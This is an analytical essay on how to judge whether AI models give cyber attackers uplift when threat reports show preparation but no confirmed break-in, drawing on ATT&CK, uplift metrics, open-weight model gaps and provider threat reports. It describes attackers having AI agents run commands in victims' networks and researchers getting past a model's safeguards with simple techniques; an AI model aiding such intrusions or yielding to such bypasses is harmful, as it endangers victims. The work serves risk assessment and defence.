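# How to judge whether AI helps cyber attackers when the evidence shows preparation but no confirmed break-in

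## Preparation, break-in and uplift: what is being judged

People who attack computer systems use AI models in their work, and providers, the companies that run the models and receive users' requests, can see part of it. A provider sometimes finds that a criminal or a state-backed group holds one of its accounts, closes the account and publishes what it saw. Security firms and governments publish similar findings, and all of these publications are called threat reports. They commonly describe an attacker who used AI to research targets, write scripts and build tools, but nobody has confirmed that the attacker broke into a victim's systems. This leaves open the AI's uplift, which is how much it helped compared with what the same attacker could have done without it.

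In an invented case, a provider's staff find an account whose user spent two weeks on a single freight company. The user asked the model which of the company's systems can be reached from the internet, who works in its IT department, and what publicly known weaknesses affect its brand of remote-access software. The user also had the model write two programs, one to sort the collected information and one to find and copy documents on an office network. The provider bans the account and warns the company. By then the conversations are two months old, and the company keeps its logs for only thirty days. Its security team finds nothing odd in the remaining logs, but nobody knows whether anyone broke in.

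"Did AI help this attacker?" sounds like one question here, but it is really four:

- Did the attacker use AI?
- At which stage of the attack?
- Did a break-in follow, meaning unauthorised access to a victim's system?
- Would the result have differed without AI?

Different people hold the evidence for each question. The provider has the conversations, so it can answer the question about use and most of the question about stage. It cannot see the freight company's network, so a break-in counts as confirmed only when the victim, an investigator or recovered evidence establishes it. Anyone answering the question about uplift has to estimate, because nobody has a record of the attack the same person would have carried out without the model.

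The usual mistake is to treat the answer to one question as the answer to another. For example, a headline writer might see two weeks of AI use and report an AI-powered attack, or a sceptic might see no confirmed break-in and conclude that the AI made no difference. Both have reached a conclusion without checking what the attacker could have done alone.

### The attack chain

Identifying the stage at which AI was involved requires a list of stages. Security analysts describe an attack as a chain that runs from preparation through break-in to outcome, which is what the attacker finally gains or damages, such as stolen data or a stopped service. The arms manufacturer Lockheed Martin drew up a well-known version with seven stages. ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attacker behaviour, is more detailed. The American non-profit MITRE maintains it from observations of real attacks and sorts the behaviour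 into 15 "tactics", each a goal that the attacker has at some point. The right-hand column below roughly shows where each tactic falls relative to the break-in.

| Tactic | What the attacker is trying to do | Usual position |
|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | Gather information for planning | Before access |
| Resource Development | Build, buy or steal what the operation needs | Before access |
| Initial Access | Get into the network | The break-in |
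| Execution | Run malicious code | After access |
| Persistence | Keep the foothold | After access |
| Privilege Escalation | Gain higher-level permissions | After access |
| Stealth | Hide, and look like normal activity | After access |
| Defense Impairment | Break security tools so that defenders cannot see or trust what is happening | After access |
| Credential Access | Steal account names and passwords | After access |
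| Discovery | Learn how the environment is laid out | After access |
| Lateral Movement | Move from system to system | After access |
| Collection | Gather the data of interest | After access |
| Command and Control | Communicate with the compromised systems and steer them | After access |
| Exfiltration | Take the data out | After access |
| Impact | Manipulate, interrupt or destroy systems and data | After access |

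Older papers list 14 tactics because they predate MITRE's split of Defense Evasion into Stealth and Defense Impairment, described in its *Updates* (2026) for April.

Attacks are less orderly than the table suggests. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) built numerical models of nine kinds of attack on top of ATT&CK in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, and they warn that attackers may use the tactics in a different order, repeat some or skip some. A few attacks also do damage without a break-in. Someone who floods a website with traffic until it stops responding has reached Impact without Initial Access, so the absence of a break-in is not reassuring in such cases. For the larger group of attacks that need a way in, the important division is between the top two rows and the rest.

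### What counts as preparation

"Preparation" here means Reconnaissance and Resource Development. Much of reconnaissance never touches the victim's systems, since an attacker can read job adverts, staff profiles and public registers without sending the company any packets. But in what MITRE calls active scanning, the attacker probes the victim's systems over the network to see what they run, which can leave traces in the victim's logs. This is still not a break-in, and the traces alone don't show that anyone entered the systems.

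Resource Development includes obtaining servers, web addresses, online accounts and malicious software. MITRE also lists obtaining AI tools as a separate technique under this tactic. So a finding that an attacker signed up for a model and used it is enough to establish preparation.

Two items that ATT&CK lists under Resource Development can involve a break-in. An attacker can buy access to a network from somebody who has already broken into it, so the break-in comes before the buyer's preparation. An attacker may also take over a third party's server or email account to use against the real target, which is a break-in at the third party. It helps to ask whose systems are meant before writing that there was no break-in.

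Preparation also happens mostly where the victim cannot see it. MITRE's *Pre-compromise* (2020), a page on what defenders can do about these two tactics, states for nearly every technique that the behaviour takes place outside the scope of a company's own defences. A provider sees the research and tool-building, but it normally loses sight of the attacker at about the point where the victim's logs would begin. One would therefore expect its reports to show plenty of preparation and no break-in, whether or not break-ins followed.

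### Tools made early for use later

An attacker can make a tool in one stage of an attack and use it in another. In the invented case, the attacker wrote the program for finding and copying documents during preparation. It serves Collection and Exfiltration, so it is useless until the attacker is inside the freight company's network. Making such tools early is ordinary practice, since the malware that MITRE lists under Resource Development includes backdoors and tools for use after a compromise. Information gathered during Reconnaissance can also be useful later, by helping an attacker decide what to go after once inside.

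The content of a request is therefore weak evidence of how far an attack has got. *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) draws on more than 12,000 recorded attempts to use AI in cyberattacks and sorts examples by phase. Some examples concern the late stages of an attack, such as help with picking out sensitive documents from a large store of data. Such a request is equally consistent with an attacker who already has stolen files and one who is still preparing and has none. An assessor should record both the stage at which the attacker used the AI and the stage the help was meant for.

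In some of their models, Murray and colleagues set the chance of success for both preparatory tactics to 100 per cent, because an attacker who fails at those never launches the attack. They counted the quality of the preparation in the later steps instead, since better research leads to a more vulnerable group of victims and better-made malware is more likely to get past antivirus software. Someone who asks only whether the attacker succeeded at preparation will therefore find that nearly everyone did, with or without AI, and will miss any effect the AI's help had on the later steps.

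### What uplift means

Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, define harmful capability uplift as the increase in a user's ability to cause harm with a model, beyond what conventional tools already allow. They express it as a ratio:

U = performance with AI ÷ performance without AI

A value of 1 means that the AI added nothing, and a value of 5 means that the person did five times as well with the AI as without it. If the person could not have done the task at all without the AI, the denominator is zero and the ratio is infinite. Vaccaro and colleagues treat that result as a sign of a new capability that deserves the closest scrutiny.

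The ratio is useful but can mislead. A fivefold uplift can mean that the chance of success rises from 10 to 50 per cent or from 0.1 to 0.5 per cent. If an attacker goes from no chance to one in a thousand, the ratio is infinite. Both absolute figures belong next to the ratio whenever they can be estimated.

Uplift can also be zero, or negative if the AI wastes the attacker's time or gives bad advice, though not everyone uses the word this way. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*, a 2026 paper on how to run experiments that compare people with and without AI, reserves "uplift" for improvements and says the leading organisations contradict one another. By its account, the research institute RAND counts any gain in human performance, the UK's AI Security Institute looks at harmful tasks by bad actors, and OpenAI, when it uses the term at all, has used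 it for differences between versions of a model. Even a careful definition may not specify how large the uplift must be. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) criticises a provider for setting its danger threshold for cyberattacks at "material uplift" over public research and tools without giving a figure for what is material. Two people can agree on every fact about the freight company and still disagree about whether there was uplift, because one means any improvement and the other means a large one.

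### The forms it can take

An attacker can be better off in several ways, and a report that rules out one of them has not ruled out the others.

The most obvious form of uplift is a higher chance that a given attack works. Murray and colleagues call this efficacy uplift and compute it as the probability of success with AI divided by the probability without it.

AI can also save time. The freight company's attacker might have taken a week to write both programs unaided and an afternoon to get equally good ones from the model. Attackers can use the time saved to make more attempts, which leads to more break-ins even if each attempt is no more likely to succeed. Suppose ten groups each attempt 20 intrusions a year and 2 per cent succeed, which makes four break-ins. If AI halves the work and each group attempts 40, the same success rate produces eight.

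AI may also enable attacks by people who could not have tried before. Murray and colleagues include this in volume uplift, which multiplies the number of attackers by the number of attempts each one makes and compares the product with and without AI. For many purposes it is better to consider the number of attackers and the attempts per attacker separately, because newcomers and busier professionals call for different responses. One banned account can at most hint that more people in a population are able to attack, for instance if the user plainly could not have written the code alone.

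The last form of uplift is the ability to attack harder targets, which Murray and colleagues call target uplift. They say they have no simple equation for it, so they compared attacks on small and large organisations. They found no clear sign of target uplift for ransomware (software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays) and mixed evidence for infrastructure. These results are tentative because human experts estimated AI's effect for only one of the nine models, and the other estimates came from language models playing the part of experts. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers.

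Rodriguez and colleagues use a coarser division. Their "capability uplift" means that more people can launch sophisticated attacks, and their "throughput uplift" means more speed and scale. They concluded that AI at the time mostly provided throughput uplift. Because they tested an early-2025 model, this conclusion is a poor guide to current ones. It still shows why the forms of uplift need separate names, since a model can give attackers a good deal of uplift without providing a breakthrough capability.

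### Activity, success and uplift come apart

If the attacker had got into the freight company with a password bought from another criminal, and never opened either of the AI-written programs, the uplift would have been nil despite heavy AI use and a successful attack. If the attacker had failed because an employee happened to install an update the night before, but the model's research had raised the chance of entry from 5 to 20 per cent, the uplift would have been real despite the failure. Uplift could also be large when the provider's records show almost no activity, for example if the user asked the model a single question and the answer solved the one problem that had kept the attack from working.

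AI can't give an attacker uplift unless the attacker uses it, but the amount of use is a poor guide to how much it helped. Success or failure in one case is also weaker evidence than people tend to assume, because attacks depend partly on luck. To judge whether the result would have differed without the model, it is therefore best to compare how likely this attacker was to succeed with it and without it.

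Phishing, the sending of deceptive messages to trick people into giving up passwords or running malicious files, shows the gap between activity and effect on a larger scale. In *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk*, Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025) point out that language models write good phishing emails and that providers had reported attackers using them for this. Yet the FBI's complaint centre recorded no notable rise in reported phishing in 2023, the first full year after ChatGPT's release. An industry group that counts phishing attacks saw a sudden drop that year, which it attributed to the closure of a service that gave away free web addresses. Lukošiūtė and Swanda infer that writing the email was probably not what held phishers back, though they allow that attackers may just have been slow to adopt the tools. A count of attacks also cannot show whether each email fooled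 more people. The inference is still useful for judging single cases, because help with a step that was never the obstacle produces plenty of activity and little uplift.

The opposite error is to assume that capable attackers who use AI are capable because of it. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) cautions that, in organisations generally, AI use and better performance can occur together without one causing the other. Groups that adopt new tools early may have been skilled already.

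All of this makes the comparison with the unaided attacker the thing to settle first, since every later step depends on it. The assessment then runs in this order:

1. Fix the baseline, meaning what this attacker could have done without the model.
2. Read the threat report for what its publisher actually saw, and at which stage.
3. Decide how much the lack of a confirmed break-in tells you.
4. Estimate how far the help changed the chance of success.
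5. Check that estimate against experiments with people and tests of AI agents, which are models that run commands and carry on through many steps.
6. Write the judgement with its uncertainty, and choose what to do.

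## Choosing the baseline: what the attacker could do without the model

The freight company's attacker spent two weeks preparing with AI, and we can't observe how those two weeks would have gone without it. Experimenters address this problem by withholding AI from a control group, but a real case has no control group. An assessor therefore has to construct the baseline from evidence about the attacker and the alternatives available at the time.

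"Without the model" can mean without one company's model, in which case the attacker may switch to another company's. It can also mean without any AI, which still leaves the attacker with search engines and many free attack tools. The choice of baseline can affect the conclusion about whether AI helps attackers more than any fact about the attack does.

### Five possible baselines

| Baseline | What the attacker still has | Whom it mainly serves |
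|---|---|---|
| No AI and no other aid | Their own knowledge | Almost nobody, since it credits AI with things a search engine would have supplied |
| Search engines and existing attack tools | Roughly what attackers had before language models | A government judging AI as a whole |
| Another provider's model | A rival service, with its own safeguards and monitoring | A provider deciding whether to restrict its model |
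| A model with downloadable weights | A model on the attacker's own or rented machines, which no provider can switch off | A provider deciding on restrictions, and a defender planning ahead |
| Hired help | A paid programmer, or network access that another criminal has for sale | Anyone judging an attacker with money and contacts |

A provider that refuses a request or closes an account takes away only its own model, so it can prevent only the marginal uplift, which is the difference between its model and the best substitute this attacker could use. A government asking whether AI has made attacks more likely needs to compare the model with search engines and ordinary tools instead, because comparing one model with another leaves out the help that both provide.

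A defender such as the freight company does not control any of these models. For planning, it needs to know how likely an attacker is to succeed with everything now available, and how much that likelihood has risen since the company last reviewed its defences. The downloadable model deserves particular attention because no ban will remove it.

Hired help is easy to overlook when setting the baseline. If a gang could have paid a programmer to write the document-copying program, the model saved it a fee, a wait and the risk of trusting a stranger, but a beginner with no money or contacts could not have hired anyone. Any substitute belongs in the baseline only if the attacker in question could have found it, afforded it and made it work.

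### A worked example

Suppose an attacker succeeds in 5 per cent of attempts without AI, using search engines and ordinary tools. With a downloadable model the figure is 12 per cent, and with the provider's model it is 15 per cent. The numbers are invented, but the arithmetic is the same for real ones:

AI's uplift = 15 − 5 = 10 percentage points

The provider's marginal uplift = 15 − 12 = 3 percentage points

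Over 1,000 attempts, that makes 50 break-ins without AI, 120 with the downloadable model and 150 with the provider's. If the provider shuts out all these attackers and they all switch to the downloadable model, it prevents 30 break-ins, not the 100 it would prevent if they had to work without AI. A journalist could correctly write that AI triples the success rate, and the provider could correctly reply that its model adds little, because they use different baselines.

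The marginal figure also changes when somebody else releases a model:

| Situation | Without AI | Downloadable model | Provider's model | AI's uplift | Marginal uplift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 5% | 12% | 15% | 10 points | 3 points |
| The substitute improves | 5% | 14% | 15% | 10 points | 1 point |
| The substitute catches up | 5% | 15% | 15% | 10 points | 0 points |
| The provider releases a stronger model | 5% | 15% | 22% | 17 points | 7 points |

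Once the substitute matches the provider's model, the provider's marginal uplift falls from 3 percentage points to zero. Potential victims are no safer, because the attacker still succeeds 15 per cent of the time, and a ban no longer reduces that rate.

### How fast the substitute improves

*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published in July 2026, measures how far open-weight models trail closed models on cyber tasks. Anyone can download, run and modify an open-weight model, while users can reach a closed model only through its developer's service. The leading open-weight models performed about as well as closed models released 4 to 7 months before them. Through most of 2025, the gap had been 6 to 10 months.

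The lower end comes from 70 short tasks, each testing one skill, such as finding a weakness in a program. GLM-5.2, released by the Chinese company Z.ai in June 2026, roughly matched Anthropic's Opus 4.6 from February on these tasks. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found the same in its own tests (CAISI, 2026). The upper end comes from cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where a model must carry out an attack in many steps. In a 32-step range that AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5 from November 2025. AISI regards this as weaker evidence because it has far fewer ranges than short tasks.

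Z.ai has since released GLM-5.3. The US standards institute NIST, which includes CAISI, puts it about four months behind leading US models, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, written for the research organisation Epoch AI, estimates a longer gap. Both estimates fall within AISI's July range.

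In the worked example, a gap of 4 to 7 months means that a downloadable model would reach 15 per cent roughly that long after the provider released its own. The provider's 3-point advantage would then disappear, unless it had released a better model by then. This conversion is rough because models with similar test scores may still differ in how much they help a person attack a real company.

The gap can also widen suddenly. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* places Anthropic's Mythos Preview, announced in April 2026, about seven months ahead of the trend on cyber tests, and AISI warned that its July result could not predict whether open-weight models would make a similar jump. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) gives measurements of the gap that summer. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, averaged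 17 steps on the 32-step range, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best US models. In 41 tasks on building an exploit (a program that takes advantage of a software flaw), Kimi K3 never gained the ability to run code of its choosing on the target, while the best models did so in 20 tasks on average.

The overall gap between the model and its substitute can be misleading about preparation. AISI's ranges begin when the attacker already has access to the network, so they don't test research on a company and its staff. *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, by the security research firm Irregular, reports that in one test suite GLM-5.2 often completed reconnaissance or an early exploitation stage but didn't solve any challenges. So a substitute can be good at the early work and poor at finishing an attack. If a provider's records show only preparation, the assessor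 should ask how well the substitute does that preparation, because the marginal uplift may be smaller than the overall gap suggests.

Safeguards also complicate the comparison. In the Kimi K3 tests, UK AISI and CAISI switched off the US models' safeguards to measure the models' full capabilities, but an attacker with an ordinary account would have the safeguards on. AISI found that safeguards hardly hindered its tests of open-weight models. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64 and 100 per cent of the time with simple techniques that failed against Anthropic's Claude models. The researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with GLM-5.3's developer, Z.ai, so their comparison deserves some caution. If refusals reduced the provider's model from 15 to 11 per cent for the attacker in the example,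 the downloadable model, at 12 per cent, would be the better tool, and the provider's model would give the attacker no marginal uplift.

### How the attacker's skill sets the baseline

The 5 per cent baseline applies only to the beginner. A more practised attacker might succeed 13 per cent of the time unaided and 16 per cent with the same model, an uplift of 3 points. An assessor who mistook this attacker for the beginner would subtract 5 instead of 13 from 16 and report an uplift of 11 points, nearly four times the true figure.

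AISI grades its short tasks by the experience they require, which gives a rough scale of skill. The easiest tasks suit someone with a technical background but little security experience. The next three levels call for one to three years in security, three to ten years, and more than ten. An assessor can grade the model's help on the same scale and compare it with what the attacker could probably do already. Help at the one-to-three-year level could give a data analyst something they could not have made themselves, but it would mostly save time for someone with a decade of security experience.

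The assessor rarely knows who the attacker is, so they have to infer skill from indirect evidence. Most of that evidence is in the requests that providers hold. A user who can't tell why a simple script fails and keeps pasting the error back in is probably inexperienced. But experts also ask simple questions, because asking is quicker than looking something up or because the task is outside their specialty. Mistaking them for beginners makes the uplift look too large. An assessor can also mistake a beginner for an expert, since a beginner can copy an expert-sounding request from a forum or have another model write it. How the user handles a wrong answer is probably better evidence than how the request sounds, because spotting the mistake takes knowledge that a copied request doesn't supply.

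The attacker's servers, web addresses and accounts can also be evidence of skill. Someone who keeps the servers for different victims separate and never reuses an account has probably done this before. However, a beginner can rent a professional set-up from a criminal service, and an assessor who mistakes the service's skill for the beginner's will set the baseline too high and miss real uplift. Skilled groups sometimes choose cheap, common tools because these attract less attention, which may lead the assessor to set the baseline too low.

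Where they exist, the attacker's earlier operations are the best evidence because they show what it has achieved. But linking an account to the wrong group can make the estimate too high or too low. Even if the group is right, the person using the account may be a new recruit with little of the group's experience. The group may also have used AI in its earlier operations, so its record would already include some of the uplift that the assessor wants to measure. Operations from before the group had access to capable models are a safer baseline, though they are weaker evidence of what its current members can do.

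The evidence will often fit both a beginner and a professional. In that case, it is better to report the uplift for each than to pick one and hide the doubt.

### The baseline in safety frameworks

Providers also have to choose a baseline when they write safety frameworks, which set out how they will manage severe risks. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) counts 12 companies that published or updated such a framework in 2025. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* criticises the "material uplift" threshold for giving no figure. The threshold's baseline, other publicly available research or tools, is also unclear.

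If "tools" include downloadable models, the provider in the example has to judge whether 3 points are material. Otherwise, it has to judge whether 10 points are. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* notes that many capability thresholds are similarly unclear about whether the people in the comparison already have AI.

A baseline defined as whatever is publicly available also changes over time. Each open-weight release raises it, so a model could be over the threshold in March and under it in September even though nobody has changed the model or the framework. That makes some sense if a provider wants to know what its own restrictions achieve. But an outsider can't tell from the result whether the model became less dangerous or the publicly available tools became more dangerous.

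In their critique of the frameworks, Stelling and colleagues gave all 12 providers less than 25 per cent for defining how much risk they accept. They also warned that several providers measure risk relative to competitors, which could let standards slip across the industry. A usable threshold would include a number, a list of permitted substitutes and a date. For instance, a provider could commit to restricting a model that adds more than 2 points over the best model available for download on 1 July 2026, and also publish the model's uplift over ordinary tools.

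### Whether substitutes make the uplift negligible

A provider could make a good case that restricting its model is pointless against preparation. A downloadable model could easily do the research and scripting in the freight company's case. Nobody can withdraw such a model, and the attacker can remove its safeguards. Even on harder work, a downloadable model can come close to a provider's own. The Straits Times reports that in Anthropic's tests GLM-5.3 produced working attacks on software flaws in 12 per cent of attempts, against 14 per cent for Mythos. And if a ban leads the attacker to use a private copy of an open-weight model, no provider will see the conversations or warn the next victim.

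The argument that attackers could use a downloadable model instead is much weaker just after a closed model has jumped ahead. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes two OpenAI models that took over a simulated network with stronger security and no planted route in. They succeeded in every completed run, while an older OpenAI model failed every time. AISI had disabled the models' safeguards and, as Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) points out, did not measure how much the models could help a human attacker. Still, a provider with a model like that can't assume that a downloadable model released months earlier is an adequate substitute.

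The price of using the models is a weak objection to the argument, although cost is a common one. At advertised prices, AISI put a long run on a cyber range at about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, compared with $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, both Chinese open-weight models. The substitute was cheaper even on tasks that both models in a comparison always solved. An attacker who wants privacy must still pay for suitable machines and spend time setting them up, and a weaker model may need more attempts. These burdens matter more to a beginner than to an established group.

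A better reply is that the provider's model is more convenient. The 3-point figure assumes that every attacker who loses access to it will switch to the downloadable model, but some won't know which substitute to use or how to run it. If half switch and half carry on without AI, their average success rate is 8.5 per cent, halfway between 12 and 5. The provider's model then has a marginal uplift of 6.5 points, more than twice the original figure. Attackers keep using closed services although downloadable models exist, which suggests that those services offer them some advantage. This isn't enough to work out what share would switch, because providers see only the attackers who come to them. Attackers who already use several models would also lose little if they lost access to one.

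The most serious difficulty arises when many providers reason the same way. Suppose three providers offer equally capable models, each giving the attacker a 15 per cent chance of success. Each provider can correctly say that its own marginal uplift is zero, because the attacker could use either of the other models. But if all three restrict their models, the chance falls to 12 per cent. Developers of open-weight models can reason similarly. If seven releases each add one percentage point, the attacker's chance rises from 5 to 12 per cent. Every developer could call its own contribution small, but nobody could undo any of the releases.

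A provider deciding alone can still use the marginal figure, since it can't restrict its competitors' models. A regulator, or a group of providers agreeing on a common rule, can change what several companies do at once, so it should instead compare the attacker's chances with and without all the models the rule would cover.

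## Reading threat reports: what was seen and what "limited" means

Suppose the freight company's provider publishes a report saying that somebody used its model to research a company and write two programs, that the model refused some requests, and that its help was limited. The provider saw the requests and the refusals, but "limited" is a comparison, and readers can't judge it until they know what the provider compared the help with and how much of the attack it could see.

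### What each observer can see

| Observer | Usually sees | Usually misses |
|---|---|---|
| Provider | The attacker's requests, the model's answers, account details | The victim's systems, and anything the attacker did with other tools or models |
| Incident responder (a specialist who investigates an attack for the victim) | Logs, malicious files and other traces on the victim's systems | The requests to the model, and most of the preparation |
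| Researcher who recovers an attacker's files | Tools, notes, stolen data and sometimes saved AI conversations | Whatever the attacker deleted or kept on another machine |
| Victim | Its own systems, what it lost and what the attack cost | Who the attacker was and how they prepared |
| Government | Complaints from many victims, seized equipment, sometimes intelligence | Attacks that nobody reports |

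The provider sees much more when the attacker uses the model as an agent that runs commands. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (October 2025) includes a Russian-speaking malware developer who got code from ChatGPT and presumably used it elsewhere. The model did not run the attacker's tools, so OpenAI could not verify anything that happened outside its service. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes attackers who had its Claude models run commands inside victims' networks. The results of such commands go back to the model, where the provider can read them, so Anthropic could report that one French-speaking activist had got into at least 14 of 42 targets.

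Providers also read what attackers write about their own success, which is weaker evidence. In OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), scammers' messages to ChatGPT suggested they were dealing with hundreds of targets at a time and making thousands of dollars a day, but OpenAI warned that it could not check this. Anthropic similarly writes that attackers of an energy company "claimed" they could control the charging of electric cars at customers' homes. Criminals have reasons to exaggerate, for instance when they report to a boss or advertise stolen data, so an assessor should keep such claims separate from what the provider saw.

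Attackers may also spread their work over several models, as OpenAI notes in the introductory page to its report, *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026). One Chinese-speaking group in OpenAI's October 2025 report used ChatGPT to look into automating its phishing with DeepSeek, a Chinese model. OpenAI did not know whether the group went ahead, or with which model. A provider that calls its help limited can therefore speak only for what its own models contributed.

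Evidence is stronger when the records of two observers match. Someone in the Chinese-speaking group registered a ChatGPT account with an email address that, according to public reports, also sent phishing messages. This links the account's user to real attacks but doesn't show that ChatGPT wrote the messages. OpenAI also found that a set of Korean-language accounts resembled the attackers described in a report by the security firm Trellix on phishing against South Korean diplomatic missions. But it found no evidence that its models had produced the malware in those attacks. The same people may have used OpenAI's models and attacked the missions without using the models' output in the attacks.

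### How OpenAI's assessment changed

The phrase "limited, incremental capabilities" comes from OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI by state-affiliated threat actors* (2024). Working with Microsoft, OpenAI had closed accounts belonging to five state-linked groups, two from China and one each from Iran, North Korea and Russia. The groups mostly looked up public information, translated text, searched for coding errors and got help with basic programming. Some also drafted material, probably for phishing.

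OpenAI did not measure how much this help had improved the groups' attacks. It wrote that their activity was consistent with earlier tests of GPT-4, in which it and outside experts had found little gain over publicly available tools without AI. In February 2024, "limited" therefore meant limited compared with search engines and ordinary attack tools, and it applied to a particular model. OpenAI's GPT-6 models have since taken over one of AISI's hardened networks, so the 2024 finding is not evidence about current models.

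By October 2025 OpenAI was making a different claim. After describing three cyber cases, it wrote that it had found no evidence of new tactics or of "novel offensive capabilities" gained from its models. It compared the help given to a Russian-speaking malware developer with what he or she could have found in public sources, and reached a similar verdict on the Korean-language accounts. OpenAI's *Operation “ScopeCreep”* (2025) had described a different Russian-speaking malware developer a few months earlier. The Chinese-speaking group in the October report had sought "incremental efficiency", by which OpenAI meant ready-to-send phishing emails, fewer language errors and quicker code fixes.

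Some of the developer's requests required detailed knowledge of Windows and a lot of debugging, while others were as ordinary as generating passwords in bulk. The developer returned to the same code across several conversations, which OpenAI took as a sign of continuing development. None of this is unusual for a malware author, so "nothing novel" seems a fair description. But a reader can't learn from it how many weeks the model saved, or whether the finished program would have worked as well without the model's help.

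In December 2025, two months after that assessment, OpenAI warned that its coming models would probably pose a "high" cybersecurity risk, according to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025). One reason it gave was that models could work on their own for longer. This is consistent with the October report, which covered what some attackers had got from existing models, while the warning was about what later models would be able to do. But the warning meant that the October finding was likely to go out of date quickly.

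OpenAI's threat reports from February and June 2026 don't show whether its October 2025 claim of little cyber uplift still holds, because neither includes a malware case. The February cases are scams, attempts at social engineering (tricking people into revealing or doing something) and covert influence campaigns. The June report, *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026), covers two groups that posted political comments and images. It would be wrong to quote the three reports together as if OpenAI had kept finding little cyber uplift into 2026.

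### Nothing new, only faster, little effect, no evidence

On the web page introducing the October 2025 report, OpenAI wrote that attackers use AI "to move faster, not gain novel offensive capability". That is two claims, and readers often take away a third, that AI made little difference. These statements need different evidence:

- "Nothing new" means that defenders already know the methods, or that anyone can find them in public sources. A provider can check this well from the conversations alone.
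- "Only faster" means that this attacker would have got to the same point without the model, but later. Nobody can say so without an estimate of what the attacker could do unaided.
- "Little effect" means that the attacker's chances, or the damage, hardly changed. This also needs a baseline, along with some idea of what happened after the preparation.
- "No evidence of effect" describes the state of the investigation. It counts for a lot if the investigator could have seen an effect and for very little otherwise.

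A lack of novelty is the easiest of these to establish and the least informative about uplift. Public instructions help only people who can follow them. Suppose 100 people read a published description of a tool and five manage to build it. If a model's help raised that number to 30, there would be six times as many working copies, but the provider could still truthfully write that the model had revealed nothing new.

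Tom's Hardware's *Hackers breach OpenAI using Claude tools, gaining access to employee accounts* describes a real case of the same kind. Security researchers in OpenAI's bug bounty programme found outdated image-processing software on its public forum. They tried to produce an exploit for it with Claude Opus 4.8 and failed, then succeeded with Opus 5. Memory errors in old software are a very familiar security problem, yet the newer model made the difference at that step. The researchers had a version of Claude with some restrictions relaxed for authorised security work, and people carried out most of the remaining attack by hand. This is only one case, but the same people tried both models on the same target, which is a much closer comparison than threat reports normally offer.

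The word "novel" also needs a definition. In its September 2026 report, Anthropic writes that none of the cyber operations it covers depended on an entirely novel technique. Yet the French-speaking activist used a previously undocumented flaw in WordPress, a common program for running websites, and a Chinese-speaking group found several unknown flaws in a security product. Both can be true if a "technique" is a general kind of attack and a flaw is one particular way to carry it out, though this distinction probably doesn't help a victim whose software has the undocumented flaw.

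A finding of "nothing new" suggests that the freight company needs no new kind of defence, and that installing updates and protecting passwords are still worth the effort. It is also evidence against one form of uplift, the ability to mount kinds of attack that nobody could mount before, but not against the others.

Describing an attacker as "only faster" can also hide a change in its odds of success. If the freight company takes ten days to install a security update, an attacker who needs two days to prepare arrives in time, while one who needs two weeks is too late. Anthropic describes a Russian espionage group whose agents checked whether security products had begun to detect its malware and then rebuilt whatever the products had caught. Human programmers can do the same work, but if it is done fast enough, defenders might always be a version behind. Anthropic presents this as possible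 "at least in theory".

#### Refusals

OpenAI noted in October 2025 that its models had consistently refused openly malicious requests. Refusals are evidence that the model withheld something, and they may have slowed the attacker, but they can't show that the help the attacker did get was unimportant. Most of the requests OpenAI saw in those cases fell in what it calls a gray zone, meaning they could be innocent or harmful depending on who made them. An assessor should therefore start from the answers the model gave and ask what somebody could do with them.

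An attacker may also carry on after a refusal. OpenAI's February 2026 report describes a user linked to Chinese law enforcement who asked ChatGPT to plan an online campaign against Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused, but the user later had it edit status reports, which suggested that the campaign had gone ahead without its help. This was propaganda, not a break-in, but it is a rare example of what someone did after a model refused. It suggests that ChatGPT's planning help was not essential, though the campaign might have been better or quicker with it.

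#### The provider's interests

OpenAI sells the models it is assessing. If it found that they gave criminals substantial help, it could face lawsuits, new regulation or restrictions under its own safety framework. Anthropic has the same reasons to understate uplift. It may also have reasons to exaggerate it, since a report about dangerous attackers makes its models look capable and its safeguards look necessary.

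These interests are a reason to give more weight to what others can check, though they don't make either company's findings false, and each company has evidence that outsiders lack. Anthropic published technical traces from several of its cases, such as server addresses, which companies can search for in their own logs. In July 2026, Microsoft had separately described how the Russian group stole data and delivered malware through hotel wifi. Outside checks like these can confirm that an attack happened and how. It is harder to confirm how much the model contributed, because that depends on conversations only the provider holds and on what the attackers would have achieved without the model, which nobody observed.

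### Anthropic's study of 832 banned accounts

Single cases can't show what attackers usually ask for. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), written by researchers at Anthropic, has the largest published sample. It covers 832 accounts that the company banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. The researchers chose these from all the accounts banned in that period because they had enough detail about each to classify the activity.

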